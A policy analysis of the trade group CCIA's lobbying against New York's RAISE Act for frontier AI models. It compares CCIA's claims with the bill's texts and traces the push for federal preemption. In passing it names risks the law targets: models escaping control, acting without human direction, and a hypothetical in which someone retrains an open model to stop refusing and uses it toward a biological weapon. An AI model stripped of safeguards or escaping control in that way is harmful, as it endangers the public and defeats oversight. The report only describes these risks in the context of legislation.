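# CCIA's lobbying against New York's RAISE Act

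## Who is CCIA, and what did the RAISE Act propose?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington-based trade association for technology companies. In 2025 it lobbied against the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a New York bill that set safety duties for companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. CCIA first asked the legislature not to vote on the bill. After both houses passed it in June 2025, CCIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Hochul signed it in December, on terms that led to a rewritten law in March 2026. CCIA continued to criticize the act after she signed it.

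### The association and its members

Trade associations such as CCIA argue on behalf of their member companies. They follow bills, write to lawmakers and sometimes sue, and no single member has to put its own name to the argument. CCIA is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. CCIA and NetChoice, another technology trade group, challenged a Texas social media law in court, and in their *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), CCIA states that it "serves the interests of its members". Any trade group would say the same, and CCIA's letters on the RAISE Act are best read as advocacy for its member companies.

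According to CCIA's own history, seven technology chief executives started the group in 1972 and moved it from California to Washington in 1975. Its early work included a white paper on anti-competitive conduct by IBM, then the dominant computer maker. CCIA says its members now employ more than 1.6 million workers and invest more than $100 billion in research and development. Those totals are for the member companies and don't show how much money or staff the association put into New York.

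Matthew Schruers, CCIA's president, listed the members in a court declaration of October 2025, which the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) reproduces. There were twenty: Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, along with firms such as Cloudflare, eBay, Intel, Pinterest, Shopify and Uber. Google, Meta and Amazon all train large general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI do not appear. So CCIA spoke for some of the bill's likeliest targets and had no mandate from several others, and its objections cannot stand in for the views of AI developers in general. (The list dates from four months after CCIA's main letter to the legislature, so a company could in principle have joined or left in between.)

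Kyle Sepe, CCIA's state policy manager for the Northeast, signed that letter. According to his staff profile, CCIA's *Kyle Sepe*, he has twelve years of experience in government affairs. He ran state government relations for Wakefern, a supermarket cooperative, and before that lobbied for property and casualty insurers in New Jersey. The duties listed in an advertisement for the post, CCIA's *Regional State Policy Manager (Northeast)*, include monitoring bills, calendars and hearings, analysing legislation, and dealing with legislative staff. Sepe asked the Assembly's two party leaders to hold the RAISE Act for the session "without a vote" in the letter of 3 June, CCIA's *AB 6453* (2025).

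### The sponsors' case

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill has two numbers, A6453 and S6953, because New York legislators commonly introduce matching bills in both houses. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists seventeen co-sponsors besides Bores, and twelve senators co-sponsored Gounardes's version.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores describes the problem as competition. Suppose company A spends six months on safety testing, while company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so next time it also tests for three months, and then for two. Neither company wants to cause harm, but each has a reason to cut testing. A legal minimum removes that reason, because rivals have to meet it too. The example is hypothetical, but Bores says that AI companies are already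 shortening their safety evaluations, and that their models could help people engineer pandemics or attack critical infrastructure.

Bores cites two earlier New York laws as precedent. In 2017 the state imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial institutions, and in 2019 it extended data security duties to any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies had to run security programmes, document them and report breaches, and in Bores's words, "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." This is decent evidence that requiring companies to write a plan and report incidents need not drive an industry out of the state. The RAISE Act also contained a ban on releasing a product, and the precedent is weaker support for that because neither earlier law, as Bores describes them, had such a ban.

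Gounardes's office made a plainer argument in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), pointing out that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans but no law required them to. Companies can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others later agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. In August, while the bill awaited the governor, its sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said in a joint statement that this disproved the claim that companies could not comply with rules of this kind (Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, 2025). The point has some force against CCIA, since Amazon was a member. Still, agreeing to a code is different from accepting New York's penalties, and the comparison only works for duties that the two texts share.

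### What the passed bill required

Both houses passed the five-page "B" print of 9 June 2025, which appears as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). An earlier print on the Senate's website would also have required yearly independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. The passed bill contains neither provision, although some later summaries attribute both to it.

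The duties applied to any "large developer", a term that depended on the definition of "frontier model". The main definition covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, at average market prices for cloud computing, so salaries and abandoned experiments were excluded. A second definition covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model qualified if the larger model met the main definition and the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

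The act defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The spending condition exempted companies that had only distilled models, since a single frontier model of the main kind already cost that much. A firm that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model, for example, would own a frontier model but have no duties under the act. Universities doing academic research were also exempt, and a buyer who acquired all the intellectual property in a model took on the duties that came with it. The act applied regardless of a company's home state, as long as its models were "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York".

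Google and Meta are the CCIA members the bill would most likely have covered. Outsiders can't be certain, because the bill named no companies and developers seldom publish what a training run cost.

Most of the duties refer to "critical harm", which means an event that kills or seriously injures 100 people or more, or does damage worth $1 billion or more. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the harm must happen in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A further clause limits when a developer is responsible for harm that another person inflicts, which is the subject of one of CCIA's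 main objections.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. This document had to describe:

- the protections against critical harm
- the cybersecurity around the model
- in detail, how the developer tests whether people could misuse or modify the model, or whether it could escape control, in ways that raise the risk of critical harm

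The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, it had to give the state a fuller version, holding back only what federal law protects. The developer had to review the protocol every year. It also had to keep its test results for as long as the model stayed in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

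Two duties went beyond producing documents. The developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. The text defined critical harm at length but did not define "unreasonable". It also did not require any agency to approve a model before release, so the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might have judged it again afterwards. A company could fairly complain that it would not know in advance which risks counted as unreasonable. The usual answer is that negligence law relies on standards of reasonableness throughout, and that companies in other dangerous industries already operate under them. However, courts have had far longer to work out what is reasonable for a car or a drug than for an AI model.

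The sponsors' summaries make the bill sound milder than this. The New York State Senate press release of 12 June lists published protocols, incident reports and civil penalties, but leaves out the deployment ban. Bores mentions the ban but describes it as covering models that the developers' "own tests find" too risky. The text has no such limit, so deploying a model that passed its developer's tests could still have broken the rule. The press release also overstates one requirement. It describes companies publishing their "risk evaluations", but the bill required them to publish the testing procedure and only to keep the results.

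A large developer also had to report each safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Critical harm itself counted as an incident. So did four lesser kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, without a user's request
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, and that anyone needs in order to run the model), or their misuse
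- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

These four kinds of event counted only if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so an ordinary malfunction would not have triggered the reporting deadline. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a short, plain description.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and private citizens could not sue under it. Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. Those sums are modest for companies of this size, since the maximum first fine is a tenth of the computing bill for the cheapest model that meets the main definition. But the attorney general could also seek an injunction, and an order to keep a finished model off the market could cost a developer much more than the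 fine.

### From passage to final law

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, despite what City & State (2025), a New York political magazine, called "intense, last-minute lobbying" by technology companies. Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, called the Senate vote "near-unanimous". Bores says that a majority of Republicans and nearly every Democrat in the legislature supported the bill. CCIA had asked that it not be put to a vote.

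After both houses of the New York legislature pass bills, the legislature sends them to the governor in batches through the rest of the year. The RAISE Act waited 180 days. If a bill arrives while the legislature is formally in session, the state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and it becomes law if the governor does neither. The governor cannot edit an ordinary bill, and two thirds of each house can override a veto.

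The chapter amendment gets around that limit. (New York numbers each year's new laws as chapters, hence the name.) While a veto is still possible, the governor's office and the legislature agree on changes. The governor then signs the bill as passed, and early in the next session the legislature passes a second bill containing the changes. The RAISE Act followed this sequence, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that brought the act closer to California's frontier AI law.

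This procedure considerably improves the odds for a lobbyist who lost in June. Before passage, opponents of a popular bill have to win over the leaders of a house or a good share of the 213 legislators. Afterwards, they need to persuade only the governor and her staff, who can negotiate in private and threaten a veto. Opponents can also gain a lot without a veto, because a narrower definition or a smaller fine may help them nearly as much. The sponsors keep some leverage, since the governor signs the original bill first and then depends on the legislature to pass the changes. Delay also matters. The RAISE Act as passed was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later.

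The dates below for the bill's passage come mainly from BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025), FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025) and Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), and those for the amendment from Wiley Rein. CCIA's letter of 3 June predates the passed text by six days, so it must have addressed an earlier version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly |
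| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate |
| 12 May 2025 | CCIA joins other associations in a letter against it |
| 3 June 2025 | The Senate bill's "A" version appears; CCIA sends its own letter the same day |
| 9 June 2025 | The "B" version appears |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the "B" version |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it |
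| 6 January 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment |
| 11 March 2026 | The amendment passes its second chamber |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment |
| 1 January 2027 | The final law takes effect |

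## What did CCIA object to, and did the bill say what CCIA claimed?

CCIA argued against the bill in two letters to legislators, a letter to Governor Hochul and a press release, all in May and June 2025. The legislature rewrote the bill twice in the same weeks. CCIA's early objections mostly concerned provisions that were in the bill, though CCIA often exaggerated them. By the time it asked Hochul for a veto, the legislature had deleted one of its two main targets, a clause on liability waivers, but CCIA still attacked it. Its complaint about open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, was better founded, and the revisions addressed only part of it.

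### The coalition letter of 12 May

CCIA first opposed the bill in a letter to the leaders of both houses. The nine signatories also included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and the R Street Institute, a think tank that hosts a copy of the letter (R Street Institute, 2025). The letter predates any amendments, so its claims should be checked against the bill as introduced.

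The signatories objected first to annual independent audits. The introduced bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, did require them. Every year, a large developer had to hire an outside auditor, give the auditor access to its unredacted records and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, later gave a better reason for concern than the coalition did. It argued in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) that there were not yet enough auditors to hire and no agreed standards for them to apply. The bill told auditors only to follow "best practices", which would give them little guidance if none exist.

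The coalition described the audits as part of a process developers had to complete before releasing a model, but the bill required the audits yearly and did not make release depend on them. The signatories also warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a launch or a significant update, but it contained no such requirement.

CCIA also claimed that the bill would shut out startups, and counted more than 2,000 of them in New York. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, replied that small startups were exempt because the duties began at $100 million of spending on computing. Encode was right about direct duties. Nathan Labenz interviewed Bores about the early bill in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and put the number of companies covered between the high single digits and the low double digits. The introduced bill did require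 newcomers to publish a safety protocol before starting a training run that would take them over the $100 million threshold, but a company about to do that is not a typical startup.

The coalition's more plausible argument was that the bill could hurt startups indirectly. Most startups build on other companies' models, so they lose out if developers delay those models or keep them out of New York. The coalition gave no evidence of how large this effect would be. Encode claimed that startups would instead gain confidence in the models they build on, but it gave no evidence either.

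The letter's signatories complained that the bill tied fines to a company's computing budget and its headcount. They were right about the computing budget. The introduced bill capped fines at 5% of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion, those caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The signatories seem to have misread the bill on headcount. It allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliating against staff who reported dangers, payable to "the employee who was retaliated against", so the total would have depended on how many employees the company punished, not how many it had.

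The signatories also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for New York's universities, if the models were so dangerous. The bill exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, without naming Empire AI. That would cover much of what the project's members do with it. The question is still reasonable, since training a model at a university doesn't make it safer. But the coalition concluded that the exemption showed the whole effort was unnecessary, which doesn't follow, because legislators often exempt groups they think are unlikely to cause the problem.

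The letter also raised the bill's reach beyond New York and developers' responsibility for what other people do with their models. CCIA made the second issue the main subject of its own letter three weeks later.

### CCIA's own letter of 3 June

The bill's text had changed by June. According to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a legislative tracking page, the Assembly printed an "A" version on 16 May, four days after the coalition letter. Open States (2025) dates the Senate's "A" version to 3 June, the day Sepe wrote to the Assembly's leaders. The Consumer Technology Association opposed the two houses' versions as one bill, so they were probably the same or close to it. The Senate text is therefore a good guide to the text available to CCIA.

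That text, also from the New York State Senate, replaced the percentage fines with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The change lowered the maximum fines for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing, by a large amount for the biggest companies, and raised them for developers that had spent less. CCIA nevertheless wrote that all the coalition's concerns "remain" and added two of its own.

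In its first objection, CCIA (2025) told the Assembly that the bill required that developers "be held liable for the actions of third parties using their models". No version of the bill required this. Under the "A" version, harm inflicted by someone else would count as resulting from the developer's activities if those activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict the harm.

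CCIA exaggerated, but its complaint about responsibility for "unforeseeable uses" identified a real gap in this wording. A general-purpose model makes many things easier, and the rule applied whether or not the developer could have foreseen the misuse or done anything about it.

CCIA's second objection concerned liability waivers. When a large company buys access to a closed model, the two sides can negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer has no direct contact with most of its users, so it relies on a standard licence in which they release it from responsibility. CCIA traced the practice to the first GNU General Public License, an early and influential free software licence, and argued that open source developers "cannot function" without such clauses.

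The "A" version voided some waivers, but far fewer than CCIA implied. It covered only liability "arising from a violation of this article", meaning the RAISE Act itself. If a firm downloaded a model and lost money because the model made an error in the firm's accounts, the licence would still have protected the developer. But the developer could not have written a licence that made its users pay its RAISE Act fines.

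One harder case was a suit for ordinary negligence that cited a developer's breach of the act as proof of carelessness. A court would have to decide whether the resulting liability "arose from" the breach, and if it did, the waiver would fail. CCIA could have asked for a clarifying sentence, but it described the clause as a threat to open source licensing in general.

### What the legislature changed before the vote

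Six days after CCIA's letter, both houses printed the "B" version, which later passed. It dropped the audits, the employee protections and the waiver clause. It also tightened the rule on third parties and explicitly stated that private citizens could not sue under the act. The table compares the introduced bill, the Senate's "A" version and the passed bill on the main points CCIA objected to.

| Objection | Introduced bill, 5 March | "A" version, 3 June | Passed bill, printed 9 June | Met before passage? |
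|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audits | Required | Required | None | Yes |
| Fines tied to computing cost | 5%, then 15% | Flat $10 million, then $30 million | Same flat maximums | Yes |
| Penalty "per employee" | Up to $10,000 for retaliation | Same | None | Yes |
| Void liability waivers | For violations of the act | Same | No such clause | Yes |
| Harm by third parties | Counts if made "substantially easier or more likely" | Same | Counts only if three conditions hold | Largely |
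| University exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Unreasonable risk" undefined | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

CCIA had asked that the bill not be put to a vote, so none of this gave it what it wanted. But it did get the whole waiver clause removed, although narrower wording would have fixed the problem.

### The veto request

CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill on 13 June, the day after it passed. The letter does not seem to be publicly available, so the best evidence of CCIA's argument at this stage is its press release of 17 June. In it, CCIA (2025) claimed that the bill "would ban standard safeguards" protecting open AI research, and would eliminate the legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of other people's misuse. This repeated the waiver objection, but the waiver clause had been removed eight days earlier, and nothing in the passed bill voided or restricted any term in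 a contract.

The release was also out of date on third parties' conduct. Sepe said the bill would punish developers for uses "they can't predict or control", but the new wording required a third party's conduct to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable. CCIA warned that open developers would face lawsuits over things they did not cause or intend, but did not mention that only the attorney general could sue under the act.

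CCIA was more likely careless than deceitful, since the governor's lawyers could check the text in minutes. The release also refers to the leaders of New York's "House", which is called the Assembly. CCIA complained that lawmakers were passing flawed laws at the end of a long session, and they did vote only three days after printing the final text. The Consumer Technology Association also criticized outdated text. Its memo attacking the audits is dated 9 June, the day lawmakers removed them from the bill. But that memo was only hours out of date, while CCIA had more than a week to check the changes and was asking a governor to reject a specific document.

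The same mistake appears in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, an article for the Disruptive Competition Project by Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In the body of the article, Ebers says that some lawmakers still want to add third-party audits, but his conclusion criticises the act for "mandating perpetual audits" and for overriding contracts, neither of which the passed bill did. The rest of the article makes the case about vague duties more carefully than CCIA did. The site is generally regarded as a CCIA project, but the article does not name the association, so its arguments are best credited to Ebers. The article is undated, but it mentions the federal budget act of July 2025 and describes the RAISE Act as awaiting Hochul's decision, so it was written between July and December of that year.

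### Who answers for a stranger's misuse?

The passed bill was far from CCIA's description of it, as an example shows. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model above the 10^26 threshold and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model, retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and uses it to help make a biological weapon that kills 200 people.

The company is a large developer. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, because the definition includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The deaths pass the threshold of 100, and a biological weapon is one of the two routes to critical harm. (If the stranger had instead used the model as a tool in a $2 billion fraud, the act would not have applied, unless the model had acted with no meaningful human intervention.)

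Under the "A" version, the next step would have been simple: did the company make the attack substantially easier or more likely? If the model's help was important, the answer is yes. Under the passed bill, which the New York State Senate publishes as the "B" print, the harm counts as the result of the company's activities only if all of these are true:

- **The company's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.** If the stranger could have got the same help from a textbook or another free model, the company has a good defence.
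- **The stranger's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.** It is easy to foresee that somebody will strip the safeguards from a published model. It is much harder to show that a mass killing was a *probable* consequence, as opposed to a possible one.
- **Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.** The attorney general might argue, for example, that the company should have kept certain biology data out of the training.

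Even if all three hold, the company may not have broken the law, because causing critical harm was not itself a violation. The attorney general would still have to prove that the company failed in one of its duties, most likely by releasing the model when doing so created an unreasonable risk. The company could then face a fine and a court order, although an order could not undo the release of the weights. In its defence, the company could argue that the stranger, or anyone else, was responsible.

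The victims' families would get nothing under the act, but they could still sue for negligence under existing law. Bores made a similar point in the Assembly debate, saying that the common law already dealt with liability after the fact and that the bill was about what developers had to plan for.

CCIA read the bill as making a company liable for harm a stranger caused with its model, whatever the stranger chose to do. It compared this to blaming an engine maker when a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes. By the passed bill's standard, the engine maker would not be responsible if it could not have foreseen the modification or could not reasonably have prevented the explosion. The coalition's version of the analogy, in which a car manufacturer answers for "every accident on the road", was even less accurate, since the bill covered only catastrophes.

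Encode replied that the bill did not make developers liable for the misuse of "derivative models", meaning modified versions of the original. This is closer to the text than CCIA's account, but it understates developers' legal risk. Although no clause imposed liability for a derivative model as such, the safety protocol had to cover tests for misuse and modification. A developer could have broken the law by releasing a model after its tests showed that a cheap modification would make the model dangerous.

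### The case that survived the rewriting

CCIA would have had a decent argument if it had attacked the passed bill as written. It starts with those tests, because the developer had to keep the results. If something then went wrong, these records would be the attorney general's best evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. A developer that tested thoroughly would build a stronger case against itself than one that tested badly. (The bad tester might be in breach for other reasons, so it isn't clear that carelessness would pay.)

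The third condition is also much harder on open-weight developers. The company in the example could almost certainly have prevented the attack, or at least made it harder, by not publishing the weights. The bill did not specify whether keeping a model closed counts as an "alternative design" or a "security measure". If a court decided that it does and that it would have been reasonable, nearly every open release would meet this condition, and the developer would have to rely on one of the other two not being met.

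Ebers mainly objected that a developer has to judge the risk before release, when it can only guess at most uses, while the state judges that decision afterwards, knowing what happened. The bill defined neither "appropriate safeguards" nor "unreasonable risk". Encode gave the usual defense of reasonableness standards and added that detailed technical rules would soon go out of date. Both points are fair, but in making them Encode came close to conceding that the first developers to face a case would learn the standard from it.

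Ebers also argued that the bill put every duty on developers and none on the people who modify or deploy their models. Legal scholars often say that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For ordinary mistakes, such as a hospital using a model for a task it handles badly, that will often be the user, so Ebers has a good point. The argument is weaker for the harms the act covered. A person building a weapon will not take precautions because a statute requires them, and the developer may be the last party both willing and able to prevent the attack. Encode similarly argued that prosecuting the attacker is right but may come too late.

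After release, a company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for the copies already in circulation. An open-weight developer that discovered a serious danger at its yearly review could only warn people and change its next model. Existing law also applied, and an open-weight developer would usually have less money than its closed rivals for cases under either the bill or existing law.

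The bill made some allowance for open models. Its cybersecurity duties covered only models "within the large developer's control", as Encode pointed out, and the 72-hour period for reporting an incident began only once the developer learned of it. Bores defended the bill as neutral between open and closed models. Labenz found this defence "quite compelling" and hoped the bill would push open-weight developers to invest in new safety techniques.

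CCIA told the Assembly that the law should not "unduly tip the scales" towards either open or closed models. The bill applied the same rules to both, but those rules would have burdened open models more. Whether that is undue depends on whether publishing the weights of a very capable model adds to the risk of mass harm. If it does, a law about that risk should burden open releases more. CCIA's letter and press release list the benefits of open models but don't address how dangerous a published frontier model could be.

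## Did CCIA argue that frontier AI rules belong in Washington?

In Albany, CCIA argued only briefly that frontier AI rules belong in Washington. It wrote about liability in its 3 June letter and 17 June press release, and did not ask for federal rules in either. Over the same months, though, it encouraged Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, without insisting that a federal standard come first.

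Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject. Congress could replace the states' frontier AI safety rules with its own, leaving developers with one set. It could also block the states' rules and write its own later or not at all, leaving developers with only general law in the meantime. Supporters of either policy tend to say they want to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, so it's easy to confuse the two.

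### The federal argument in Albany

Before the vote, CCIA came closest to arguing for federal rules in a coalition letter of 12 May, which the R Street Institute hosts. The signatories warned that the bill would make New York "a de facto national regulator" and might conflict with other state or federal frameworks. They had a point about the bill's reach, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for one state. But they asked for industry best practices, enforcement of existing law and targeted rules on misuse, and did not propose a federal law.

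Sepe went slightly further in written testimony to a state Senate committee on 15 January 2026, after Hochul had signed the bill. In CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2026), he argued that "in the absence of a single federal framework", a state that regulates AI broadly would probably put itself at a competitive disadvantage. This economic argument is weaker for the RAISE Act than for some other laws, because the Act's duties depend on where a model is available, so a developer can't escape them by moving to New Jersey. New York would lose out mainly if developers kept their models from New Yorkers, and Sepe gave no evidence that any planned to. Later in the testimony, discussing a different bill, he said that state AI laws could overlap with federal rules and cause confusion "without clear preemption or coordination strategies".

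CCIA told New York's legislators little else on the subject. It may have thought they would not welcome the argument that AI regulation should be left to Congress.

### The comparison with California

CCIA made its fullest patchwork argument in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, an article published on 14 October 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision. California had just enacted SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents. In the article, Sepe and Aodhan Downey, his counterpart for the western states, compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act and warned that companies "may face a medley of compliance burdens". The table shows whether their four most concrete comparisons are accurate.

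| Point | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as mass harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | Right numbers, misleading description |
| Public computing | No provision | Plans for a public computing consortium, CalCompute | Yes for the bill, but New York already had Empire AI |

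*New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, a client note by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives the same California figures for reporting and penalties. It adds that New York's deadline could start once a developer reasonably believed an incident had happened, while California's rule requires definite knowledge, so the gap between the two was wider than the number of days suggests.

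Downey and Sepe called New York's harm threshold "more stringent" than California's. It is more stringent only in that fewer events meet it, which makes the law lighter for developers. An accident that seriously injured 70 people and did little other damage, for example, could meet California's threshold but not New York's. Readers of an article about New York's heavier burdens would probably have thought "more stringent" meant stricter on developers.

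The point about public computing is also odd, because five months earlier CCIA had signed the coalition letter, which praised Empire AI, the New York universities' computing project. CalCompute and Empire AI may differ in who can use them, but the lack of a public computing programme in this bill did not mean New York had none. And such a programme has little bearing on whether developers face conflicting duties.

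Downey and Sepe mentioned the duty to have safeguards, but they also left out arguably the strongest contrast, which is that the passed bill banned deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and SB 53 has no equivalent. They also didn't mention that the two laws covered different companies. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that most of SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the RAISE Act counted spending on training. A company with no products and a very large training budget could therefore have faced all the duties in New York but only a few in California. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup that people in the industry think is in that position.

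CCIA had not wanted New York to copy California, either. According to the article, it joined a coalition letter against the California bill and still had "major concerns" about the law. It objected that SB 53 made developers justify their redactions and did not clearly exempt them from responsibility for models that unrelated parties had substantially modified. In a summary of state legislation the following month, CCIA (2025) warned that SB 53's compliance burdens might slow AI development.

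This weakens the patchwork argument as CCIA made it. If differing state laws were the main problem, the obvious request in October would have been for New York to match California. Downey and Sepe didn't ask for that or for a federal law. They also complained that both states focused on large developers and ignored risky models from small ones, although the coalition had attacked the RAISE Act in May by saying it would harm startups. Someone could hold both views, for instance by wanting a law based on what a model can do rather than what it cost, but CCIA didn't propose one.

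### What CCIA asked of Congress

CCIA was much more direct in Washington. On 13 May 2025, the day after the coalition letter, CCIA (2025) welcomed a House committee's proposal for a moratorium on enforcing state and local AI regulations. Schruers, its president, said CCIA was "encouraged" and spoke of the need for a consistent approach. The moratorium contained no safety rules for frontier models. If it had become law, it would probably have made the RAISE Act unenforceable while it lasted.

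Two weeks later CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) that Congress should override state rules that "single out AI for special restrictions", which he called discriminatory. Nearly any frontier AI law is discriminatory by that definition, because it addresses a risk particular to AI. In June, in CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), Wagener compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access, and described a pause on state regulation as making way for "a uniform federal approach". This is the clearest link CCIA made that year between blocking state laws and having a federal policy. The precedent is a loose one, because the 1998 law worked without a federal internet tax, while a pause on state safety rules leaves a gap until someone writes new ones.

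The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill (Washington Examiner, *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*). In October, CCIA (2025) told the White House's science office that about 200 new state AI laws could create a patchwork. When congressional leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November, Wagener estimated in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that the federal budget would gain $600 billion over ten years, up from $269 billion in May.

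That number depends on a large assumption.

Nearly all of it, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. Wagener took Penn Wharton's estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and credited the entire gain to preemption. But Wagener also writes that adoption would "slow significantly" without preemption, so part of the gain would arrive anyway. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

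Wagener also cited 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 as evidence of fragmentation. His data ran to 10 July, before California enacted SB 53, so none of the 131 was a frontier AI law. They may still burden companies that use AI in hiring or medicine, but they are weak evidence that developers of the largest models faced conflicting rules.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.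 It could not cancel those laws because, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains, only Congress can pass a law that preempts them.

CCIA does not appear to have issued a statement on the order itself, but it soon made its position on preemption clear. On 28 January 2026, less than two weeks after Sepe's testimony in Albany, its vice president for federal affairs, Brian McMillan, signed Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories supported preempting certain state AI laws for a limited period while Congress developed a national framework. They stressed that existing laws would continue to apply, but did not say how long the period should be or what the framework should require.

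CCIA's statements that March were vaguer. CCIA (2026) backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to promote AI standards and guidelines through federal agencies. Four days later the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI policy, and CCIA (2026) responded that federal action should be "appropriately tailored". Neither statement mentioned preemption. So CCIA supported federal standards in general terms, and supported blocking state laws before any such standards existed. It did not describe in any of these statements the safety rules it would accept for frontier models.

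### Did the states create a patchwork?

The RAISE Act's sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores said the best version would be federal but "the optimal version is one that exists". More than a year later, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law, so the sponsors were right not to expect one soon. State laws also give Congress a reason to act and something to copy, even if, as proponents of preemption could argue, states make a federal deal harder by acting first.

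Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) gave a stronger reply to the patchwork argument in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They examined the RAISE Act after Hochul's negotiations had brought it close to SB 53, and found that it often copied California's text. The two laws shared core transparency duties, the main coverage thresholds and many definitions. They concluded that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted.

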